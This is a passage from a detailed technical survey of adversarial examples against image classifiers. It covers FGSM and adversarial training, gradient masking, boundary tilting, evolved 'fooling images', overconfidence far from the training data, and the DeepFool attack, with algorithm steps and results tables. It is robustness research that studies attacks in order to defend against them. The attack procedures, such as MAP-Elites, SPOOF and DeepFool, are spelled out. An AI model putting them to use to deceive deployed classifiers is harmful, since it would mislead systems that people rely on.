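Under the linear explanation, any perturbation that points even partly along the gradient will fool the classifier if it is large enough. An attacker would have to be more precise if adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets, because the perturbation would have to land inside one.

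To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image of a 4 along its gradient-sign direction, using negative and positive values of ε, and recorded the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits followed straight lines with occasional bends. Once the network's answer was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε.

The plot covers one image and one network, but it fits the 2013 finding that longer perturbations in the same direction transfer better. Both results are evidence against the idea that the attacker has to find a precise point in input space.

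Broad regions of adversarial examples help explain transfer, but not why different networks often give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. That classifier turns out much the same when trained on different samples of the data, so it makes much the same mistakes.

They tested this by showing adversarial examples made for a maxout network to two other classifiers, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. In an RBF network, the score for a class is high only near a learned template and falls off in every direction. When both classifiers in a pair got an image wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, while the RBF network matched the maxout network 54.3% of the time and softmax regression 53.6% of the time.

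The 84.6% fits the hypothesis, but the other two figures are harder to explain. Two classifiers picking wrong digits at random would agree about 11% of the time, and the supposedly nonlinear RBF network agreed far more often. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that it has a strong linear component. The agreement could also arise because some digits look alike, so that a damaged 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0 for almost any classifier. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used MNIST, where a linear classifier on raw pixels already does fairly well, so an ImageNet network may not resemble a linear classifier to the same degree. Goodfellow and colleagues say their hypothesis doesn't account for all the shared mistakes. Later researchers looked for the cause in patterns in the data that different networks all learn.

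### Models that might have resisted

The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence when wrong was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. (Its ten outputs evidently don't have to add up to 1, since the highest would then be at least 10%.) Goodfellow and colleagues count this as a kind of immunity, because such low confidence is at least a warning that the answer may be wrong. The same property protects the network against images of pure noise.

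RBF networks generalise poorly because a template that responds only to pictures similar to it misses a digit that has shifted or changed shape. The researchers tried deeper networks with similar units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data. They suspected that the properties that make a network easy to train also make it easy to attack.

Two other ideas did worse. One was that each network has its own quirks, which would average out over several networks. But an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

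The other idea was that a generative model would distinguish adversarial images from real digits, because it learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. The team tested one such model, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of adversarial ones. They left open whether another kind of generative training might help.

### Training on one-step examples

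Making fresh adversarial examples throughout training had been impractical with L-BFGS. With FGSM it takes one extra gradient per picture, and Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary and adversarial losses:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The linear case makes the effect easy to see. For a two-class linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and a constant b, the ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The attack reduces the correct class's margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weight sizes, so the adversarial loss is

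log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it fades once the classifier has a large margin. The difference mattered in practice. Maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, while L1 weight decay with a coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%.

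Adversarial training reduced one maxout network's error on ordinary MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was not statistically better than an earlier 0.79%. Adversarial training also cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the trained network misclassified one, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

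Random noise did not work as a substitute for adversarial perturbations in training. Networks trained on images with ±ε added to each pixel at random still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack, and those trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε had an error rate of 90.4%. The linear argument explains why, since random changes mostly cancel out and the network rarely gets a difficult example to learn from.

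Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more than the 17.9% for examples made with its own gradients. This should have been a warning, because an attacker with full access to a network ought to do better than one who borrows examples from another network.

Tests on ImageNet made it obvious that training on a one-step attack could leave a network vulnerable to the iterative version. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network, a successor to GoogLeNet, with a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, this training raised accuracy against it from 29.5% to 73.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than a percentage point. Against the iterative version, the network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7%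 for a network with ordinary training.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the networks had learned to infer the label from that perturbation. The researchers call this label leaking. They rechecked the 2014 MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to explain its improvement.

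Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained this failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust to every small perturbation or by making its loss curve so sharply around each picture that the gradient no longer points towards the perturbations that would fool it. The second outcome, called gradient masking, weakens the attack without making the network much safer. Their measurements on the ImageNet network were consistent with gradient masking. The network misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples made with its own gradients, but 36.3% of those made with a different network, Inception v4. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also restored much of the attack's strength.

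*SORA* (2026) describes how a network's accuracy under multi-step attacks can drop to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while its accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and one standard remedy is to add a random start to each training example.

One-step training is still useful because it takes less computation. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods and tested the results with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Plain FGSM training gave a robust accuracy of 37.28%. The best multi-step training gave 50.49%, and several improved one-step methods came within a percentage point of that in less than half the time. Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint from each run that did best against a multi-step attack on validation images, so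 a network that collapsed late in training could still get a respectable score.

### The boundary-tilting objection

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the first step of the linear explanation. Adding pixels increases w·r, but it also increases w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between the two stays constant, so a larger image should be no easier to attack.

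They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s. The number of pixels rose more than fiftyfold. To make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the test digits, the ℓ2 perturbation had to be 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image in the black class turns its right half grey and then white, at which point the image actually belongs to the white class.

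Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is geometrical. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary that tilts along a direction of low variance still separates the training images, because they barely extend that way, but it passes very close to them. In their example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images, but it reduces a point's distance from the boundary from about one unit to about 0.16.

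On MNIST, Tanay and Griffin controlled the tilt of the classifier's boundary by varying how strongly training penalised large weights. With a strong penalty, the perturbations were visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. With a weak penalty, the classifier overfitted the training images, the boundary tilted sharply, and the perturbations became faint and noisy, like the static in the panda figure. They hypothesised that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem.

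Their first objection is correct for the digits they used, because enlarging a digit also enlarges the pattern that identifies it. It fails when the weights have no particular alignment with the picture. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analysed networks with random weights and inputs x of length √d, where d is the number of input values. They proved three things that hold with high probability:

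- The output stays around 1 in size, however large d becomes.
- The length of the gradient also stays roughly constant.
- The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A single gradient step of roughly constant length is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. Relative to the length of the input, that step shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so having more dimensions helps the attacker. Bubeck and colleagues describe the theorem as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. But random networks are untrained, so this is evidence about a network's structure and not about the effects of training.

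In the best test of dimension on trained networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 and trained separate networks on each size. Smaller changes per pixel were generally enough to fool the networks trained on larger images. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on pictures of vegetable seeds, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from about 4 grey levels to 1.7. This drop contradicts a constant ratio, but it is modest for a 39-fold increase in pixels and far smaller than ε·m·n would give with fixed weights. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

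Trained networks are also not very linear. On a standard Inception v3, Tramèr and colleagues compared the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks and found an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space this large would score well below 0.01, so a single gradient contains useful information, but most of the perturbation from the stronger, multi-step attack is in other directions.

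Boundary tilting also has gaps. If the tilt came from overfitting the quirks of a particular training set, networks trained on different data should tilt in different ways, and their adversarial examples should transfer less than they do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that later researchers found some adversarial examples on the surface where natural images lie, which is a problem for explanations that place them off it. The idea has stayed in use, though. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), for instance, conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

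The linear explanation still accounts for why finding adversarial examples takes so little computation, since networks are close enough to linear for one gradient to reveal a damaging direction. But the black and white half-images are a counterexample to the stronger claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The cause also depends on which patterns the weights pick out, which the 2014 argument does not address. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose yet another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism.

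## 2014: unrecognisable images classified with high confidence

The attacks described so far change the label a network gives to a picture that people can still recognise. In December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune presented "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They made these images to look like static or abstract patterns to a person, but a network assigns them to classes such as "robin" or "baseball" with over 99% confidence.

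A fooling image has no original, so there is no perturbation to measure. The attacker can use any picture and only has to raise the network's confidence in the chosen class. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune attacked a version of AlexNet with a top-1 error of 42.6% on ImageNet and a version of LeNet with an error of 0.94% on MNIST.

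### The search

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, changes them at random and keeps the ones that score best. Most such algorithms work towards a single goal. Theirs, called MAP-Elites, searches for images of every class at once. It keeps an archive with one place per class, which holds the image that has scored highest for that class so far. Each step works as follows:

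1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Make a copy with random changes, or mutations.
3. Run the network on the copy to get a probability for every class.
4. Put the copy in the archive for any class where its probability beats that of the stored image.

A mutated copy of a "lizard" image can therefore become the highest-scoring "dog" image so far. The algorithm doesn't use gradients, so it works as a black-box attack on any network whose output probabilities are available to the attacker.

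The effect of a mutation depends on how the algorithm stores an image. In the direct encoding, an MNIST image is a list of 784 grey values, and an ImageNet image has three colour values for each of 256 by 256 pixels. The values start at random. Each has a 10% chance of mutating at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because the values change independently, the results look like television static.

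The indirect encoding stores each image as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian is symmetric about its centre, so passing x through one makes the left half of the picture mirror the right. Passing y through a sine repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Mutations alter the CPPN's nodes, connections and weights, so one mutation can change the whole picture. Every CPPN starts with no hidden nodes and gains them over time, so the search starts with simple patterns.

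Nguyen and colleagues hoped to get recognisable pictures, and CPPNs can draw them. On the website PicBreeder, people bred CPPN pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often matched the name the breeder had given them.

They also tried gradient ascent, a white-box method. They started from the mean of the ImageNet images plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable. When they also shrank the pixel values slightly at every step, the pictures became easier to recognise and the average confidence was 98.6%.

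### Results on MNIST and ImageNet

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find, for each digit, an image that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs took only a few generations. None of the images looked like handwritten digits, although the CPPN images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars and those for "2" a horizontal bar near the bottom.

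Because MNIST is a small dataset, Nguyen and colleagues thought a network trained on 1.3 million photographs might be harder to fool. It was harder to fool with directly encoded images, whose median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had images with at least 99%. CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence is 60.3% on all the ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% on those it labels correctly. A confidence threshold that rejected most of the CPPN images would therefore also reject many correctly labelled photographs.

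The search had the most trouble with cats and dogs, which account for well over a hundred ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations, but the experiment can't establish which is right. The network has seen more pictures of cats and dogs than of most other things, so it may have overfitted to them less. Alternatively, an image that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise the scores for similar breeds, and the softmax function then divides the probability among them.

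### What the search exploits

Many CPPN images contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and that there is no benefit in drawing the rest of the object.

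Many of the images also repeat one element. CPPNs naturally produce repetition, so this could have been a side effect of the encoding. To check, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that recognised whole objects should instead become less confident when shown dozens of buttons in an arrangement that no real remote control has. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. Later experiments on texture and shape tested this idea more directly.

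If the features come from the training data, other networks trained on the same data should respond to them too. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images for each network, and tested them on the other. The two ImageNet networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, and the two MNIST networks to 46.0%. Across different designs, AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random agreement on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be 0.1%.

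High confidence transferred less well. Both ImageNet networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. When two networks agreed on a label, the network the image was evolved for was nearly always more confident. The search therefore finds features that several networks have learned and then tunes them to one network.

Combining networks did not prevent the attack. The researchers evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had images with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network.

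### Are the images really unrecognisable?

Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own judgement that people could not recognise most of the images, though they acknowledged that a few, such as the "chain-link fence", do resemble their class. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this on 200 people. They showed each person 48 of the CPPN images, each with AlexNet's label and a random label from another image, and asked which label came from the machine. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all 48 labels were available for each image, 88% of participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

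That last figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a participant could count towards it by matching the network on just two of the 48 images. They calculated that blindfolded participants would score 45% on this measure. The average participant matched AlexNet on 10% of the images, against 2% for guessing, and agreement on 21 of the 48 images was no better than chance.

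They also ran a new experiment with more plausible wrong answers. For an image of a glowing orange curve, which AlexNet labels "volcano", participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, participants agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% for a group given random alternatives. People can apparently see that an image has the colours or curves of a certain group of objects, but usually can't tell which object the network will name. "Unrecognisable" fairly describes most fooling images, though not the fence.

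### Training with a "fooling" class

Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend MNIST networks by training them to put fooling images in a class of their own, but it didn't help. They added an eleventh class to MNIST, filled it with 6,000 CPPN images, retrained the network and evolved new images against it. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, adding 1,000 new images each time. Median confidence in the new images varied from round to round, but it never fell below 72% and was 99.15% for the last network.

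On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the network's error on ordinary photographs stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 in the fooling class, so it had evidently learned to detect the style of CPPN drawings in general. This explains why the defence worked against more CPPN images, but gives little reason to expect it to work against images made another way.

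### Discriminative models and random noise

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that these networks are discriminative models, which learn p(y|x), the probability of each label y given a picture x. Such a model divides the whole input space among its classes, including the vast areas with no training pictures, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside the assigned region, far from any decision boundary, can get a high confidence without resembling a starfish.

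Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model, which also learns the probability p(x) of the picture itself, could lower its confidence whenever p(x) is low, but the generative models of 2014 couldn't handle ImageNet. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later findings that cast doubt on the idea, because generative models can also assign high probability to pictures unlike their training data.

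Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix to the FGSM paper. They used an older term, rubbish-class examples, for inputs that a person would not put in any of the available classes. If their linear explanation was right, such inputs should be easy to find, because a linear model's scores become more extreme as the input moves further from the data. They therefore tried random noise without any search, drawing each pixel value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5.

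| Classifier | Dataset it was trained on | Error on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate sigmoid per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the evolutionary search was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the structure of the CPPN images came from the search method. The search method explains only part of that structure. Symmetry and repetition do come from CPPNs, since the same AlexNet also gave high confidence to static. But CPPNs have no built-in preference for red stitching, so the stitching in the "baseball" image must come from AlexNet's scores.

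An attacker using noise also can't choose the class. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 network's errors were "frog", and none were "airplane" or "truck". To target a class, Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from the noise towards it. A single try succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten classes, and 24.7% of the time for "airplane", the lowest, so a handful of tries is enough. They also trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but it still failed when they added one gradient-sign step to the noise.

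Most of the inputs in the MNIST test could not exist as image files, which weakens the test. Real MNIST pixels lie between 0 and 1, but about two thirds of the values from this Gaussian distribution fall outside that range.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, high confidence far from the data is practically unavoidable. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions in which a ReLU network is linear, apart from an added constant, are finite in number. They are also convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't enter it again. The line must therefore eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

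α(vₖ·x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls steadily ahead of the others, and its softmax probability is

1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(α(vⱼ − vₖ)·x + aⱼ − aₖ))

with the sum taken over all the other classes. Every exponent falls towards minus infinity as α grows, so the probability tends to 1. With two classes, equal constants and a lead of 0.2 for each unit of α, the confidence is 55% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 50.

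The theorem holds for almost every x as long as no two classes have identical weights in any region, and identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only means α has to be larger. In RBF networks, by contrast, all the logits shrink to zero far from the data, so every class gets nearly the same probability. This is consistent with the 0% error in the 2014 noise test.

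Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so images can't move arbitrarily far from the data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to images directly. To test what happens in practice, they multiplied random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. For ordinary networks, the median α was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. After they moved the values back into the valid range, over 98% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%, so the high confidence didn't depend on impossible pixel values. Smoother noise images were less effective, with an average confidence of 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and only 46.3% for the MNIST one.

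The theorem applies more directly to inputs with no natural limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends it to a network that receives a brain scan and a point in time, where the scan stays fixed and only the time grows. The scan's values then act as constants in the first layer, leaving a ReLU network whose only input is time.

Hein and colleagues also tried to lower the confidence through training. Their first method, CEDA, adds noise images to the training set and penalises high confidence on them. The second, ACET, borrows from adversarial training. It changes each value in a noise image by up to 0.3, searching for the version on which the network is most confident, and applies the penalty to that version. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Confidence split evenly between the ten classes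 would be 10% for each.

| Input | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA solved the problem for ordinary noise but not for noise that an attacker had adjusted. Goodfellow and colleagues had found much the same with Gaussian noise. ACET dealt with both kinds of noise without raising the test error. Neither method made any difference on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show different things.

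Researchers were still working on this problem in 2026, when Tang, Du and colleagues argued in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* that noise is the wrong training material because it is too far from the ambiguous cases. They compress the training images into short codes, find neighbouring groups of codes that point in very different directions, and blend them into pictures with features of more than one class. These pictures make up half of each training batch, and the network learns to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given one.

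For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the new method reduced average confidence on CIFAR-100 images from 86% to 65%, while ACET reduced it only to 82%. The new method also raised test error from 5.8% to 7.5%, and ACET still did better on adjusted noise, at 10% against 26%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10 images, the new method raised average confidence from 56% to 62%.

### Repeating the 2014 experiments on newer networks

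*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of results like Hein and colleagues', which concern ReLU networks. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compare the patches with one another, because they use a smooth function in place of ReLU. Vision transformers are no safer in practice, though. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the 2014 attacks on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, running each attack with the 2014 settings and again with a larger budget.

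They also added a much simpler attack, SPOOF. It starts from a black image and repeatedly changes one randomly chosen colour value to a new random one, keeping the change if it raises the target class's probability. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | Images tried per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2014 settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
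| CPPN, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct encoding, 2014 settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Direct encoding, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

With the 2014 settings, the AlexNet results closely match the original ones. The results with the larger budget show that static fooled AlexNet poorly in 2014 because the search stopped too early. SPOOF also supports, this time on ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues' suspicion that elaborate search methods are unnecessary. Its finished images are almost entirely black, with between 1% and 4% of their pixels changed. Its mean confidence on AlexNet is only 75%, well below the median, so it works less well on some classes.

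The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with static or with SPOOF, even though it is the newest design. But it dates from 2020, so these results don't show how the strongest classifiers of 2026 would perform.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the fooling-class test, using 10,000 fooling images for each network. SPOOF, with 150,000 tries per class, still reached a median confidence of at least 97% on all three networks. The CPPN attack's median on AlexNet fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, a far smaller drop than in 2014. But Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which left the features that the attacks exploit unchanged.

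## 2015: DeepFool and the smallest perturbation

Researchers can judge how safe a network is around a given picture by finding the smallest change that gives the picture a different label. In 2015 they had two methods for estimating this change. L-BFGS found small perturbations but took seconds or minutes per picture. FGSM was fast, but the attacker had to fix the size of the perturbation beforehand. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that computes both the direction and the size of the change from the network's gradients.

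### Robustness as a distance

Let k(x) be the label a network gives to picture x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the network's robustness at x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

The size of the smallest perturbation is the straight-line distance from the picture to the nearest decision boundary. The definition uses the network's own label, not the correct one, so it also covers pictures the network already gets wrong.

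To score a whole network, they divide each picture's distance by the length of the picture itself and take the average:

ρ = average of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂

The ratio equals the root-mean-square change divided by the root-mean-square pixel value, which makes pictures of different sizes easier to compare. A score of 0.01 means that, on average, a change with a root-mean-square value 1% of the picture's is enough to alter the label.

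### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface is perpendicular to it, and w points in exactly that direction. Moving the picture by t times w changes f by t‖w‖², so the move that brings f to zero is

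r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂²

and its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

For example, if a two-pixel picture is x = (3, 4) and the classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖₂² = 25. The smallest perturbation is −20/25 times (3, 4), or (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. It moves the picture to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero.

With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights wₖ and its own score fₖ. The boundary between the current class c and class k is where their scores are equal, so it behaves like the boundary of a two-class classifier with weights wₖ − w_c. The distance to it is

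dₖ = |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ − w_c‖₂

The attacker computes this for every other class and heads for the smallest.

The closest boundary is not always the one with the network's second choice. If the runner-up trails the top class by 2 points and the weight difference has norm 1, that boundary is at distance 2. Another class might trail by 6 points but have a weight difference of norm 6, which puts its boundary at distance 1 because the gap closes much faster as the image changes.

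A network can also become more confident without the distances changing. Doubling all the logits raises its confidence, but it doubles both the gap and the norm, so their ratio stays the same.

### From linear classifiers to networks

A deep network has curved boundaries, so the formula isn't exact. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, takes the step that would be right for that linear classifier, and then does the same again from the new position:

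1. For every class except the original one, compute the gap between its score and the original class's score, and the gradient of that gap with respect to the pixels.
2. Divide the size of each gap by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient to estimate the distance to that class's boundary.
3. Move the picture straight towards the boundary with the smallest estimate, by the estimated distance.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go back to the first step.

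The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three were usually enough.

With two classes, DeepFool is a version of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. Newton's method follows the tangent of a curve to the point where the tangent reaches zero, then repeats from there with a new tangent. A picture has thousands of pixel values but there is only one equation to satisfy, so many different steps would reach a point where the tangent is zero, and DeepFool takes the shortest one.

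A one-dimensional example shows why the algorithm needs a final adjustment. Let f(x) = x² − 2, with its boundary at √2, or about 1.4142, and start at x = 3. The first step lands on 3 − 7/6 = 1.833, the second on 1.462 and the third on 1.415. Each step gets closer to the boundary, but no number of steps would cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. Here, the total of −1.585 becomes −1.617, which puts x at 1.383, just across the boundary.

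On ImageNet, the first step of the loop takes the most computation because each of the 1,000 classes needs its own gradient. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a version of DeepFool in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, that lets the user limit the number of classes tested and the number of iterations. It lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack only. The published algorithm has no box constraint, so it can push pixel values outside the valid range unless the user clips them.

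DeepFool can minimise other norms too. For ℓ∞, the attacker divides each score gap by the ℓ1 norm of its gradient, the sum of the absolute values, and changes every pixel value by the same amount:

r = (|f′| / ‖w′‖₁) sign(w′)

where f′ is the gap for the nearest class and w′ its gradient. In the two-pixel example, the sum of the weights is 7, so both values fall by 20/7, or about 2.86. The largest change is now 2.86 instead of 3.2, but the ℓ2 length rises slightly, from 4 to 4.04. This step has the same form as FGSM, except that DeepFool calculates the size of the change for each picture.

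### Comparison with FGSM and L-BFGS

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks, including GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet). The table gives the average ratio of perturbation length to picture length, with the time per picture in brackets. They timed the MNIST and CIFAR-10 attacks on a laptop and the ImageNet attacks on a graphics card.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
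|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network (NIN), CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not tested |

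DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS is speed. Both attacks try to minimise the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation for each picture separately, and on NIN their results were almost the same, at 0.023 and 0.024. But DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per picture, while L-BFGS took more than 50. This speed made it practical to measure the robustness of ImageNet networks for the first time.

The GoogLeNet figure means that the perturbation's L2 norm averaged about 1/500 of the image's. (The paper's text gives 1/1,000, which doesn't match its table.) If typical pixel values are around the middle of the range, the typical change is about a quarter of one 8-bit step per value. Rounding would erase many of these changes if the attacker saved the result as an ordinary image file.

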